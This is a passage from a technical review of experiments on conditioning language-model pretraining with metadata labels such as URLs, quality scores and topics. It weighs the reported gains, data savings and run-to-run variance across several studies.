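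In one set of runs, models with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens that included the biographies of 320,000 people. When the biographies made up 25% of the text or less, the models recalled almost none of the facts. Recall rose only once the share exceeded 30%. For models with 410 million parameters, trained on the biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy rose from almost zero at a share of 30% to 80% at a share of 40%. More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each person.

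Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as competition for space. Suppose a model can store only $M$ bits, and let $F(M)$ be the lowest loss on web text that it can reach with them. A bit spent on biographies lowers the loss on biographies by $p$, the probability that any given fact comes up there. A bit spent on web text lowers the loss there by $-F'(M)$. If biographies make up a share $r$ of the data, they are worth learning only when

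$$r\,p > (1 - r)\,\bigl(-F'(M)\bigr)$$

Below this point, every bit is best used for web text, and extra training doesn't change that. Larger models gain less from each additional bit used for web text, so rarer facts become worth learning. If web loss falls as a power of model size with exponent $\alpha$, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning should fall as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15, so doubling model size lowers the threshold by a factor of about 2.2.

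Gu and colleagues did not test a label. Under their theory it would have little effect, because it changes neither how often a fact appears nor how much the model gains from storing more web text. A model also doesn't need a label to tell a template biography from an ordinary web page, since the first few words make that clear. Gu and colleagues got around the threshold in other ways, such as keeping only 56% of the biographies so that each remaining person appeared more often. Accuracy over the whole set then rose from near zero to 40%.

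The junk data in Allen-Zhu and Li poses a different problem. A model with limited space gains little from storing people who hardly ever recur, so an ideal learner would ignore them from the start. Ordinary training loses 95% of the model's capacity to them at 100 exposures, but this is a failure of learning that longer training largely repairs. The token seems to help a model reach sooner a level it would eventually reach without it. This fits the idea that labels speed up pretraining, but gives no reason to expect them to raise the limit on what a model can hold.

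### Texts from 32 grammars

A prompt about an invented person includes the person's name, which determines the answer regardless of which group the biography belongs to. Higuchi and colleagues studied a case in which the right continuation depends on the source, which a model must infer if it has no label. They presented this work in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025.

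Their texts come from probabilistic context-free grammars. Such a grammar starts from one symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with a string of others. "Context-free" means that a rule applies regardless of the neighboring symbols, and "probabilistic" means that chance decides when several rules apply. Here is a grammar with two steps:

```
S → A B
A → 00 or 111
B → 01 or 101
```

It produces the texts 0001, 00101, 11101 and 111101, each a quarter of the time. Now suppose that half of all texts come from another grammar, which starts with the rule S → B A and is otherwise identical. Its texts are 0100, 01111, 10100 and 101111.

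A prompt of one symbol gives no information about the grammar, because half of the texts from each grammar start with 0. But the grammar determines the next symbol, which after a 0 is always 0 if the rule was S → A B and always 1 if it was S → B A. A prompt of two symbols is enough to identify the grammar, since 00 and 11 occur only with S → A B, and a label at the front identifies it before the text begins.

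The grammars in the experiment have five steps. Each step has two alternative sets of rules, and a coin toss for each text decides which set applies. That gives $2^5 = 32$ grammars. Every symbol becomes two or three symbols at each step, so the finished texts are between 32 and 243 symbols long.

Five label positions precede each text, one for each step. Higuchi and colleagues trained models with labels of depth 0, 1, 3 or 5. The depth is the number of choices the label reveals, starting from the top, so 32, 16, 4 or 1 grammars remain possible. Neutral mask tokens fill the remaining positions. They fill all five positions for a random half of the training texts and in all tests without labels. As in MeCo, the loss excludes the label.

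### Equal loss, unequal texts

Without labels at test time, all the models predicted the next symbol about equally well. Higuchi and colleagues measured the loss at five positions between the start of a text and its fiftieth symbol, and the models' losses differed by at most 0.0005 at each position. The models trained on labels had a much lower loss when they were also given labels at test time.

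The results differed when Higuchi and colleagues examined the models' internal activations. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations, to identify the rule sets behind a text. When the prompt had only five symbols, the probes did about as well as random guessing on the models trained with labels to depth 3 or 5, and clearly better on the model trained without labels. The gap had largely disappeared by 50 to 100 symbols. A linear probe like theirs can miss information that a model encodes in a more complicated form, so chance-level accuracy does not prove that the model had inferred nothing.

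Next they gave the models the beginning of a text and had them write the rest. Grammatical accuracy is the share of finished texts that follow the rules.

| Label depth in training | 1-symbol prompt | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no labels) | 0.00 | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.83 ± 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.20 ± 0.40 | 0.80 ± 0.16 | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.02 |
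| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.03 |

With five-symbol prompts, the model trained without labels wrote correct texts 81% of the time. Training with labels to depth 3 reduced this to 7%, and training with labels to depth 5 reduced it to zero. With ten-symbol prompts, the depth-3 model recovered completely.

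The benefit on longer prompts is much smaller than the damage on short ones. At 25 symbols, the models with labels to depth 1 and 3 beat the model trained without labels by 6 or 7 points, about twice the margin of error. At 50 symbols they lead by 2 or 3 points, which is roughly the margin of error. The depth-5 model never clearly beats the model trained without labels, although its labels were the most informative. Higuchi and colleagues explain this pattern using the decomposition in the previous section. They argue that labels make the rest of the task easier to learn but give the model less practice at guessing the label.

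The collapse on short prompts is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal losses. If a model samples each symbol from its own predictions and 99% of its texts break the rules, its total loss on the rest of a real text must exceed the minimum by at least $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ on average. Spread over 240 symbols, that is 0.019 per symbol, almost forty times the largest difference in loss between the models. The model trained without labels could have the same excess loss and still write correctly 81% of the time, but that would be a strange coincidence.

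One possible explanation is that the models picked the most probable symbol at every step instead of drawing at random. The score of 0.20 ± 0.40 for one-symbol prompts suggests this, because five trials would give that score if one got every text right and the other four got none. Always picking the most probable symbol can produce unusual texts, and a model can be badly wrong about those with little effect on its average loss. If the models did this, the fall from 0.81 to zero exaggerates how much worse their predictions became.

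The scoring rule also makes it harder to attribute wrong texts to a wrongly inferred source. Higuchi and colleagues count a text as correct if the pooled rules of all the grammars could have produced it, so a model that consistently followed the wrong grammar could still pass. After short prompts, the models trained with deep labels wrote texts that no combination of the rules allows. They may have blended the predictions of several grammars symbol by symbol, which would fit the decomposition, but the accuracy figures are not enough to confirm this. The probes are better evidence of whether the models inferred the source, and their results depend on prompt length in the same way.

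### From grammars to web pages

The models in the grammar experiments have 12 layers and a width of 768. Allen-Zhu and Li count 88 million parameters in a GPT-2 model of that size, less than a tenth as many as in the main MeCo model. A larger model might learn to infer the grammar from the same amount of unlabelled text. Higuchi and colleagues did not vary model size, so their results don't show whether the damage on short prompts is smaller in larger models.

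The models trained with labels also had only half as many unlabelled texts to train on as the comparison model. A model trained on that half alone would show how much of the damage comes from having fewer unlabelled texts and how much from the labels themselves. Having fewer could matter a good deal if the skill develops late. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a small transformer trained on artificial text learned to distinguish truthful texts from untruthful ones without labels, but only after a phase of memorization. If models learn to recognize grammars in a similar order, those with half the unlabelled texts might just be at an earlier stage.

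Training can also force a model to infer the source of its text. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), every training sequence comes from a newly generated artificial language, so no label could refer to a language the model already knows. The model can lower its loss only by inferring the language from the sequence so far, and its predictions become sharper as the sequence gets longer. A model doesn't get this practice from a labelled document, because the label already identifies the source.

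MeCo also gives the model practice at inferring the source, but Gao and colleagues save the unlabelled text for the end of training. Unlabelled text made up 50% of the grammar models' training data, against 10% of MeCo's, but the grammar models had no period in which inferring the source was the only way to lower the loss. The translation experiments of Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a period can help, since their fastest schedule ended with one. The grammar results therefore do not show whether a cooldown would repair the damage on short prompts.

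The labels are also unusually informative. A label to depth 5 completely specifies the rules of its text, and all 32 grammars are equally common. A domain name leaves most of a page's content undetermined, so web labels are in this respect closer to depth 1 or 3 than to depth 5. Depth 1 did no visible harm at five symbols, though its margin of error there was wide.

Prompt lengths do not carry over either. Five symbols from a tiny alphabet contain much less information than five English words, and a thirty-word benchmark question may already reveal a lot about the kind of text it belongs to. The direction of the effect could still carry over, as the web-text result in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* suggests.

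## Training runs on web text

To test labels on web text, researchers train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one with labels and one without, and compare their scores on the same benchmarks. Training a model with 1.6 billion parameters took about 1,500 H100 GPU-hours, so Gao and colleagues ran each setting only once.

### The main MeCo result

The main comparison used 160 billion tokens of DCLM for training and prompts with five solved examples and no label for testing. The reference models were a standard model trained for longer and another trained on documents that a quality classifier ranked in the top 70% of a larger pool.

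| Training | Tokens | Perplexity | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 13.2 | 55.7 |
| Standard, with data selection | 160 billion | 13.3 | 56.0 |
| Standard, longer | 240 billion | 12.9 | 56.7 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 13.3 | 56.7 |

Adding labels raised the score by one point, as much as training on another 80 billion tokens did. The comparison with data selection is less informative than it looks, because the DCLM team had already used the same classifier to pick its documents, leaving less bad text for a second pass to remove. Gao and colleagues claim only that labels still help after data selection, not that they beat it in general.

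Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA and 3.3 on TruthfulQA, which together account for 85% of the one-point average gain. The other eight tasks gained only 0.2 points on average, and three of them (CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQA) got worse.

The standard model's final OpenBookQA score of 46.0 also looks unusually low, since the same run had scored 50.2 after 48 billion tokens and the longer run reached 49.8. Some of MeCo's lead on this benchmark may therefore be due to chance. On TruthfulQA, the standard model's score fell from 39.1 after 16 billion tokens to 35.2 at the end, perhaps because the model learned common falsehoods from its training data. The MeCo model finished at 38.5.

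Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, retested the released MeCo model on every question in each benchmark instead of a sample. Their scores are within 0.4 points of the originals on six of the seven shared benchmarks. On the seventh, TruthfulQA, they got 36.3, about two points lower. They did not retest the standard model, so their work supports the MeCo scores but not the size of the gain.

### Other sizes and corpora

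Gao and colleagues trained six more pairs, varying first the model size, then the corpus, and finally whether attention could cross from one document into the next. The last column of the table leaves out OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA to make the gains easier to compare with those from interleaving below, where the tests include neither.

| Parameters | Training text | Standard | MeCo | Gain | Gain on the other eight tasks |
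|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 51.5 | 51.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM, 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 billion | DCLM, 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 8 billion | DCLM, 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | C4, 160 billion | 50.5 | 51.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb, 160 billion | 53.2 | 54.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
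| 1.6 billion | DCLM, 160 billion, attention across documents | 55.0 | 56.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

MeCo scores higher in all seven pairs, by 0.8 points on average. If labels made no difference, MeCo would have an even chance of winning each pair and would win all seven less than 1% of the time. The pairs are not fully independent, since they all use the same test questions, but their agreement is still better evidence than any single pair. Without OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, the average gain falls to about half a point, but MeCo still scores higher in every pair.

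OpenBookQA scores improve in all seven pairs, and ARC-Easy scores improve in six. Both benchmarks consist of elementary science questions. HellaSwag scores get worse in four pairs, and MMLU scores change by less than a point in every pair. The labels therefore seem to help with some kinds of question and to have no effect, or a slightly harmful one, on others.

Gao and colleagues report that billion-parameter models gained more than the smallest one, though they note that the trend is noisy. The gains did not grow beyond 1.6 billion parameters. They were 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 for the models with 1.6, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter pair is weak evidence of how large models would respond. Training at that size was unstable, so Gao and colleagues lowered the learning rate, and their budget allowed only half as many tokens. The models saw 10 tokens per parameter, compared with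 100 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model, and both scored below their 3-billion-parameter counterparts. The pair still appears to be the largest controlled comparison, because the developers of bigger models trained with labels, such as *Step 3.5 Flash*, have not published a matching run without them.

Judging by the standard models' scores, DCLM has the highest quality of the three corpora and C4 the lowest. The gain was about the same size on each, so labels seem to help with carefully filtered text as well as rougher text. On C4, however, two thirds of the gain came from TruthfulQA, which rose by 7.5 points. The gain was spread most evenly on RefinedWeb, where nine of the ten tasks improved.

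The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the baseline. When Gao and colleagues let attention run across all the documents in a training sequence, as many training programs do, the standard model lost 0.7 points and the MeCo model only 0.1. They suggest that the addresses make the model less sensitive to noise from neighboring documents. Blocking attention between documents gives a standard model some of the same benefit, and in their runs it also made training 25% faster. Labels might therefore help more in training runs that don't already block it.

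### From one point to a third less data

The abstract of the MeCo paper gives the benefit as "33% less data", which is easier to grasp than a point on a ten-task average. To get such a figure, one picks a score $a$ and compares the number of tokens that each kind of training needs to reach it:

$$s(a) = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{label}}(a)}{N_{\text{plain}}(a)}$$

Gao and colleagues compared MeCo with standard training at MeCo's final score, 56.7. Standard training took 240 billion tokens to reach that score, while MeCo took 160 billion, or 33% fewer. This reduces computing time by about 770 GPU hours out of 2,300.

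We could equally well start from the standard model's final score, 55.7, and ask when MeCo passed it. Gao and colleagues published scores for every 16 billion tokens. MeCo had 55.4 after 112 billion and 56.1 after 128 billion. A straight line between the two gives

$$112 + \frac{55.7 - 55.4}{56.1 - 55.4} \times 16 \approx 119$$

billion tokens, a saving of 26%. The same calculation works for any of the standard model's earlier scores.

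| Standard training | Score | MeCo tokens for the same score | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 billion tokens | 53.1 | 47 billion | 2% |
| 64 billion | 53.0 | 46 billion | 28% |
| 80 billion | 54.0 | 70 billion | 12% |
| 96 billion | 54.0 | 70 billion | 27% |
| 112 billion | 54.3 | 80 billion | 29% |
| 128 billion | 54.7 | 89 billion | 30% |
| 144 billion | 55.0 | 96 billion | 33% |
| 160 billion | 55.7 | 119 billion | 26% |
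| 240 billion | 56.7 | 160 billion | 33% |

The estimates fluctuate early in training, because the standard model's score sometimes did not change over 16 billion tokens, and then settle at roughly 25 to 35%. The gap in score peaked at 1.5 points at 144 billion tokens, then narrowed to 1.0 as the standard model improved more near the end of training.

Most of these readings use models whose training had not finished. Models usually improve as the learning rate gets low, and by the schedule's formula the rate was about 25% of its peak after 119 billion tokens, compared with 10% at the end. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) warns that this unfinished decay can distort comparisons between intermediate checkpoints. The 26% figure is probably too low, because a MeCo run planned to stop at 119 billion tokens would have completed its schedule and probably scored above 55.7. The 33%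 figure compares two complete runs, so it avoids this problem.

The estimated saving is still rough because the standard model improves slowly at this stage. It gained one point from its last 80 billion tokens, so a quarter of a point corresponds to 20 billion tokens. If MeCo's true average were 56.45 instead of 56.7, the saving would be 27%. If it were 56.95 and the standard model kept improving at the same pace, the saving would be 38%.

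*q0* (2026), which studies training on a small dataset that the model sees many times, uses the same kind of interpolation but on a curve averaged over several runs. Averaging removes some of the noise, but accuracy is still very slightly lower after 1.2 billion tokens than after 1.0 billion. Where a curve is that flat, a tiny difference in score can determine whether the estimated saving is large or zero.

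### Full addresses mixed in throughout

The other main result on web text comes from *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. Their labels were full page addresses instead of domain names, and they used interleaving instead of a cooldown, with 10% of the data unlabelled. They could therefore test any checkpoint without a label immediately, whereas each point on MeCo's curve requires a separate cooldown of 16 billion tokens.

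With five examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 over nine tasks, and the standard model averaged 46.7. A third model, trained with the marker tokens but nothing between them, also averaged 46.7, so the improvement comes from the addresses, not the extra tokens at the front. These averages are much lower than those of Gao and colleagues, mainly because the tasks and scoring software differ, so only the differences between models within each set of experiments are comparable.

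The labelled model reached the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token run, a saving of 40%. MeCo's saving, calculated the same way, was 26% of a 160-billion-token run. The two results are closer than these percentages make them look, because both labelled models reached the score about 40 billion tokens before the end of their runs. As with MeCo, the learning rate was still well above its final value when the labelled model reached that score, so a run planned for 60 billion tokens might have done even better.

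The gain is spread much more evenly than MeCo's. Scores improved on all nine tasks, from 0.2 points on Social IQA to 3.1 on ARC-Easy. Eight of the nine are also among Gao and colleagues' ten, and on these the average gain is 1.3 points, against 0.2 in the main MeCo comparison. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried the MeCo recipe in their own setup and saw no gain. The two groups' experiments also differ in corpus, length of training, learning rate and scoring, so these results may not mean that interleaved addresses work better than domain names with a cooldown. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi caution that all their results come from a single model size and dataset.

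### Short and long prompts

Higuchi and colleagues' grammar experiments suggested that training with labels should help when a prompt is long enough to reveal its source, and could hurt when the prompt is shorter. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi looked for this effect in models trained on web text by testing the same models with and without the five examples.

| Prompt | Standard | Empty markers | Full addresses |
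|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| Five examples | 46.7 | 46.7 | 47.8 |

Without the examples, the lead shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.2. This is consistent with the grammar experiments, but the effect is milder. The grammar models failed almost completely on short prompts, whereas here labels did no harm on average. One reason may be that a benchmark question on its own is a more informative prompt than a few symbols from an artificial grammar.

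WinoGrande accounts for a good part of the difference between the results with and without examples in the prompt. On that task, the model trained with addresses trailed the standard model by 2.7 points without examples and led by 1.0 with them. Across the other eight tasks, it led by 0.6 points without examples, about half its 1.2-point lead with them.

Adding five examples lengthens the prompt, but it also shows the model what form an answer should take, and the labelled model may be better at using the examples. They brought the standard model no improvement on average, because losses on WinoGrande and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, offset gains on tasks such as CommonsenseQA. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could put ordinary text from a suitable source before the question instead of solved examples. The theory predicts that this would also help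 the labelled model.

Gao and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using prompts with five examples, and they reported zero-shot results only for the MeCo model. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the gain is as large without examples. A model used mostly for short, bare questions may not get the full gain in the headline figures.

### How much the scores vary between runs

Two training runs with the same settings do not produce the same model, because the initial parameters and the order of the documents are random. A gain of one point means little if repeated runs commonly differ by that much.

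Gao and colleagues estimated the variation between runs without repeating the full training. They took the standard 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and finished it three times, each time with different documents. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1. By this measure, a one-point gain would be ten standard deviations.

The three continuations share their starting parameters and first 144 billion tokens, and the learning rate is already low when they separate, so they had little opportunity to become different. Their OpenBookQA scores are 46.0, 46.2 and 45.8, so if chance lowered the standard run's score on that benchmark, it lowered all three. *Signal and Noise* (2025), on the reliability of benchmark scores, measures the effects of random seeds and data order by comparing complete runs. The three continuations capture only the small part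 of this variation that arises in the last tenth of training.

Gao and colleagues repeated no complete run, but their seven pairs give a rough yardstick. The gains range from 0.2 to 1.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Some of that spread may be real, because the pairs differ in model size and training text, and seven values give only a loose estimate. On this basis, the average gain of 0.8 has a standard error of

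$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.17$$

which puts it almost five standard errors from zero. Single pairs are much weaker evidence. The main gain of 1.0 is a little over two standard deviations from zero, the gains of 0.6 at 3 and 8 billion parameters are less than one and a half, and the 0.2 at 600 million is indistinguishable from no effect. The case for MeCo has to rest on the seven pairs together.

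*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty runs of smaller models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across seeds overall, but a few runs were outliers. If a study trains only one baseline, nobody will notice if it is an outlier. Data savings may be less stable than scores. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) measures how many tokens are saved by a different technique, a short first stage of training on other material. The results vary from run to run and include losses as well as savings.

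*Beyond URLs*, a follow-up by Fan and colleagues with the same model and dataset, reports a three-seed average of 47.7 for the model trained with full addresses. The earlier single run scored 47.8, so that result was not a fluke. The baseline is less certain because it appears to be the same single run as in the earlier paper, with identical scores on all nine tasks. The model trained with empty markers got the same average as the baseline and serves as an informal second baseline. This is the strongest evidence for any single labelling method, and it suggests a gain of about one point.

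Fan and colleagues averaged over three seeds only for the settings that beat standard training. This hardly matters for addresses, because their lead was large, but it matters for labels with small effects. A label that truly adds 0.3 points could easily have scored below the baseline in its first run and never been run again. Labels that scored above the baseline by chance were run again, and if the first run counts toward the average, it raises that average a little.

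### Why perplexity and benchmark scores diverge

In the main MeCo comparison, labels improved the benchmark average but not the prediction of plain text. MeCo's perplexity was 13.3, worse than the standard model's 13.2, but the difference in loss is less than 0.01 per token.

The two measures capture different things. Perplexity averages over every token of ordinary web pages, including menus, product names and small talk, and very little of it depends on the facts needed for a science quiz. A model could therefore improve on the quiz but have higher perplexity because it predicts small talk less well. Gao and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models with similar losses performed differently on tasks.

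Training with labels might also produce this pattern because a MeCo model gets little practice at inferring the source of plain text. That would raise its loss mostly at the start of a document, and five solved examples in a prompt would largely make up for the weakness. If so, its loss should be higher than the standard model's on the first few dozen tokens and equal or lower after that. Gao and colleagues report only the overall figure, so this explanation remains a guess. The grammar experiments count against it, because the models there had almost equal losses at every position Higuchi and colleagues measured.

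When the label is present, the training loss is an even poorer guide to benchmark performance. In the experiments with full addresses, the labelled model's training perplexity was lower from the start. The final part of an address often contains the words of the page's title, and Fan and colleagues attribute much of the faster fall to the model copying them. To check this, they trained a model with only that part of the address. Its training loss fell almost as fast as with the full address, but its benchmark average was only 0.2 points above the baseline. Several other labels improved benchmark scores without making the loss fall noticeably faster. Fan and colleagues also saw larger spikes in the standard model's training loss, and suggest that labels may make training more stable.

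The same caution applies to two newer sets of experiments. Li and colleagues trained models with 300 and 600 million parameters from scratch on documents labelled by a language model, and report about 30% faster convergence. Part of their evidence is that the models trained with labels did better on most benchmark tasks when tested without a label. The rest is training loss, where the label gives the model a hint about the text. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of news, with the address, country and continent of each article in front. These models needed fewer tokens to reach any given perplexity than models trained without labels. The perplexity covers only the articles' own text, but the labelled models were given the label when predicting that text.

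*MAPLE* separates the effect of training with labels from the effect of having them at test time, using models trained on news from a single continent. Perplexity was lowest with labels in both training and testing and highest with labels in neither. Models trained with labels but tested without them fell in between, so training with labels improved the prediction of plain text, which it did not do in MeCo. This may be because news from one continent is far more uniform than a general web crawl, so a model loses less when the label is missing. The supporting analysis suggests that having the label at test time matters more than having trained with it.

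When benchmark scores and perplexity disagree, the benchmarks may not be the better measure. *Step 3.5 Flash*, which compared training data using models with 30 billion parameters, found that the loss on held-out text is often a more direct measure of how much a model knows. On that view, MeCo's unchanged perplexity suggests that its labels did not help the model learn more from the web overall. The extra point on the benchmarks would then come from learning more of what the tests cover, or from using the same knowledge better when answering test questions.

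## Experiments that vary the label

A label such as en.wikipedia.org could help training in several ways. The words in the address are a clue to what the page contains. The label also groups the document with others from the same website. It also puts a few extra tokens before the text, which might have some effect regardless of their content. Researchers separate these possibilities by changing the label and keeping the rest of the training run the same.

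### Random strings in place of addresses

Gao and colleagues used the main MeCo setup to train one model with each of seven kinds of label, then tested every model without a label. The last column of the table leaves out OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, which accounted for most of MeCo's gain over standard training.

| Label | Example | Average over ten tasks | Average over the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
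| None | | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| Random string for each address | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| Generated topic | Technology leader biography | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Domain name, top 0.2% only | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| Domain name, top 2% only | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.3 | 59.8 |
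| Ending of the domain name | org | 56.2 | 59.3 |

All seven labelled models beat the unlabelled one on the ten-task average. The labelled models' mean score is 56.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. That spread includes both chance and any real differences between the labels, so chance alone probably moves a single run's score by no more than about 0.2 points, unless the runs shared starting parameters and document order. The unlabelled model scores 0.8 points below the labelled mean, a large gap by comparison, though it depends on a single baseline run. Most of the differences among the labels are too small to interpret.

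The random strings are the most informative case because they separate two ways a model can learn from real addresses. It can use the words in the name, since "wiki" or "forum" gives some information about a page even if the site is new. It can also learn that documents with the same label resemble each other, whatever the label is. Replacing each address with a fixed random string removes the words but still shows which documents share a label. The average score did not change, so the meaning of the label does not seem to be necessary for the gain. Gao and colleagues conclude that it is enough to signal which documents belong together.

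Gao and colleagues did not train a control model on documents labeled with random strings assigned regardless of site. Such labels would have the same length and look but would not group the documents. If they also raised the average by a point, grouping could not be the explanation.

The generated topics show that the groups do not have to be websites. Gao and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model read the first 1,024 tokens of each document and write a topic of up to four words. They prompted it to consider genre and source as well as subject, so a label like "gaming forum" still gives some information about the kind of site. Generating the labels took about 1,500 GPU-hours, as much as the pretraining run itself, and they included them only for analysis.

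The model trained with the endings of domain names, such as "org" or "com", as labels had the lowest score of the seven on both averages and was the only one to fall below the unlabelled model on the eight tasks. These endings divide the web into a few very large groups, and Gao and colleagues take the result as evidence that whole domain names have a more suitable granularity.

They also conclude that labels for rare sites contribute to the gain, because keeping only the most common ones lowered the average by 0.3 or 0.4 points. The evidence for this is weak. Labelling the top 2% of addresses gave no better result than labelling the top 0.2%, and on the eight tasks the model with the fewest named sites has the highest score in the table. The results with random strings are also some evidence against the conclusion. If rare labels mattered much, random strings would probably do worse than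 real names, because a model can learn little about a random string that appears on only a few dozen pages, while a real name may resemble other names.

### Coarse and fine labels

*URLs Help, Topics Guide*, from May 2025, found no benefit from quality or topic labels. Six months later, Fan and colleagues, from the same group, found that both can speed up training when they divide the documents more finely. The two findings are consistent, since the later paper also includes the original quality and topic runs, with identical scores on all nine tasks.

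The quality labels come from a model that scores the educational value of web pages from 0 to 5. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages whose rounded score is at least 3, so the coarse label has three values. For the fine label, Fan and colleagues multiplied the unrounded score by ten and dropped the decimals, which gives whole numbers from 25 to 50. For the coarse topic label, classifiers assigned each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. For the fine version, a Llama model generated a free-form topic and format, such as "quantum physics, research paper".

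We can put a number on granularity. Suppose the label $c$ gives information about a document $x$. Over the whole document, the label lowers the average loss of an ideal predictor by

$$I(x; c) \le H(c) = -\sum_c p(c) \log_2 p(c)$$

bits. The mutual information $I(x;c)$ measures how much the label reveals about the text, and the entropy $H(c)$ measures how much information the label contains. With $k$ possible labels, $H(c)$ is at most $\log_2 k$, which it reaches when all are equally common. The table compares this limit with the gain in five-shot tests without a label. The setup is the same as in the group's web-address experiments on FineWeb-Edu.

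| Label before the document | Possible labels | Most information per document | Average over nine tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 46.7 | |
| Quality, coarse | 3 | 1.6 bits | 46.6 | −0.1 |
| Quality, fine | 26 | 4.7 bits | 47.3 | 0.6 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 576 | 9.2 bits | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| Topic and format, fine | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | 47.3 | 0.6 |
| Full address | About one per page | No fixed limit | 47.7 | 1.0 |

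Within each type of label, the finer version did better, and Fan and colleagues conclude that fine granularity is the key. But the number of groups can't be the whole explanation, because the coarse topic labels divide the documents into up to 576 groups and gave no gain, while the fine quality scores have only 26 values and gave 0.6 points. Some of the 576 combinations may be very rare, which would lower the information in the label, but 576 is far more than 26. Perhaps small differences in quality are more useful to a model than a topic it could recognize within a sentence or two.

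The limits also explain why most of these labels had no visible effect on the training loss. A total of 4.7 bits spread over a 1,000-token document is less than 0.005 bits per token. The label provides so little information that any improvement on the benchmarks must come from how the model learns.

CommonsenseQA accounts for much of the difference between coarse and fine labels. On this benchmark, the models with coarse labels scored 41.0 for quality and 42.6 for topics, while those with fine labels scored 45.4 and 46.0. Even the two unlabelled models differed by 1.6 points, scoring 45.1 with plain text and 43.5 with empty marker tokens in front. Averaged over the other eight tasks, the unlabelled models score 46.9 and 47.1, the coarse labels 47.3 and 47.2, and the fine labels 47.6 and 47.5. Fine labels still score higher than coarse ones, but their advantage shrinks from about 0.7 points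 to 0.3. The coarse scores also come from single runs.

In tests without solved examples, coarse labels did worse than standard training, which averaged 46.7. The quality labels averaged 45.8 and the topic labels 46.3.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) got much larger gains from coarse quality labels in *Introspective X Training*, but they included the label in the test prompt. They had a language model rate documents on five levels from "low" to "high" and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, labelling only the mathematics and code. Its average score rose from 43.1 to 48.7. The conventionally trained model could use the same labels in its prompts, so the difference comes from training. But in related runs that started from a partly trained model, the labelled model did about as well as the conventionally trained one when the prompt had no label. Coarse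 labels may therefore teach a model to tell good text from bad without changing its default behavior.

Cui and colleagues also replaced the five levels with a written critique of one or two sentences. Critiques did 2.6 points better on average than other forms of feedback. This fits the pattern in Fan and colleagues' results, since critiques are much finer labels. However, the test prompts included a critique describing good output for the task. That gives the model more information than the word "high", so some of the improvement may come from the prompt.

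### Combining labels

Addresses and quality scores can each help, but combining them did not help more. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, addresses alone averaged 47.8 in five-shot tests. Adding the coarse quality score lowered this to 46.1, which is below standard training. Adding the coarse topic and format instead gave 46.7, and using all three together gave 46.0. Fan and colleagues tried addresses with the fine quality score, which had been useful by itself. The model learned faster at first but ended training about level with the unlabelled model.

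Part of the explanation may be that the labels overlap. A page from a university site is likely to have a high educational score, so the score adds little information when the model is already given the site. *MAPLE* reports a clear example among its 1-billion-parameter models, where the address alone brought nearly all of the improvement in perplexity on labelled text and adding the country or continent changed little. About 43% of the addresses already contained a country code, usually in an ending such as ".uk". In another pair of models with a different architecture, the model trained with labels predicted labelled text better than the standard model but had worse perplexity on plain text (10.45 compared with 9.97).

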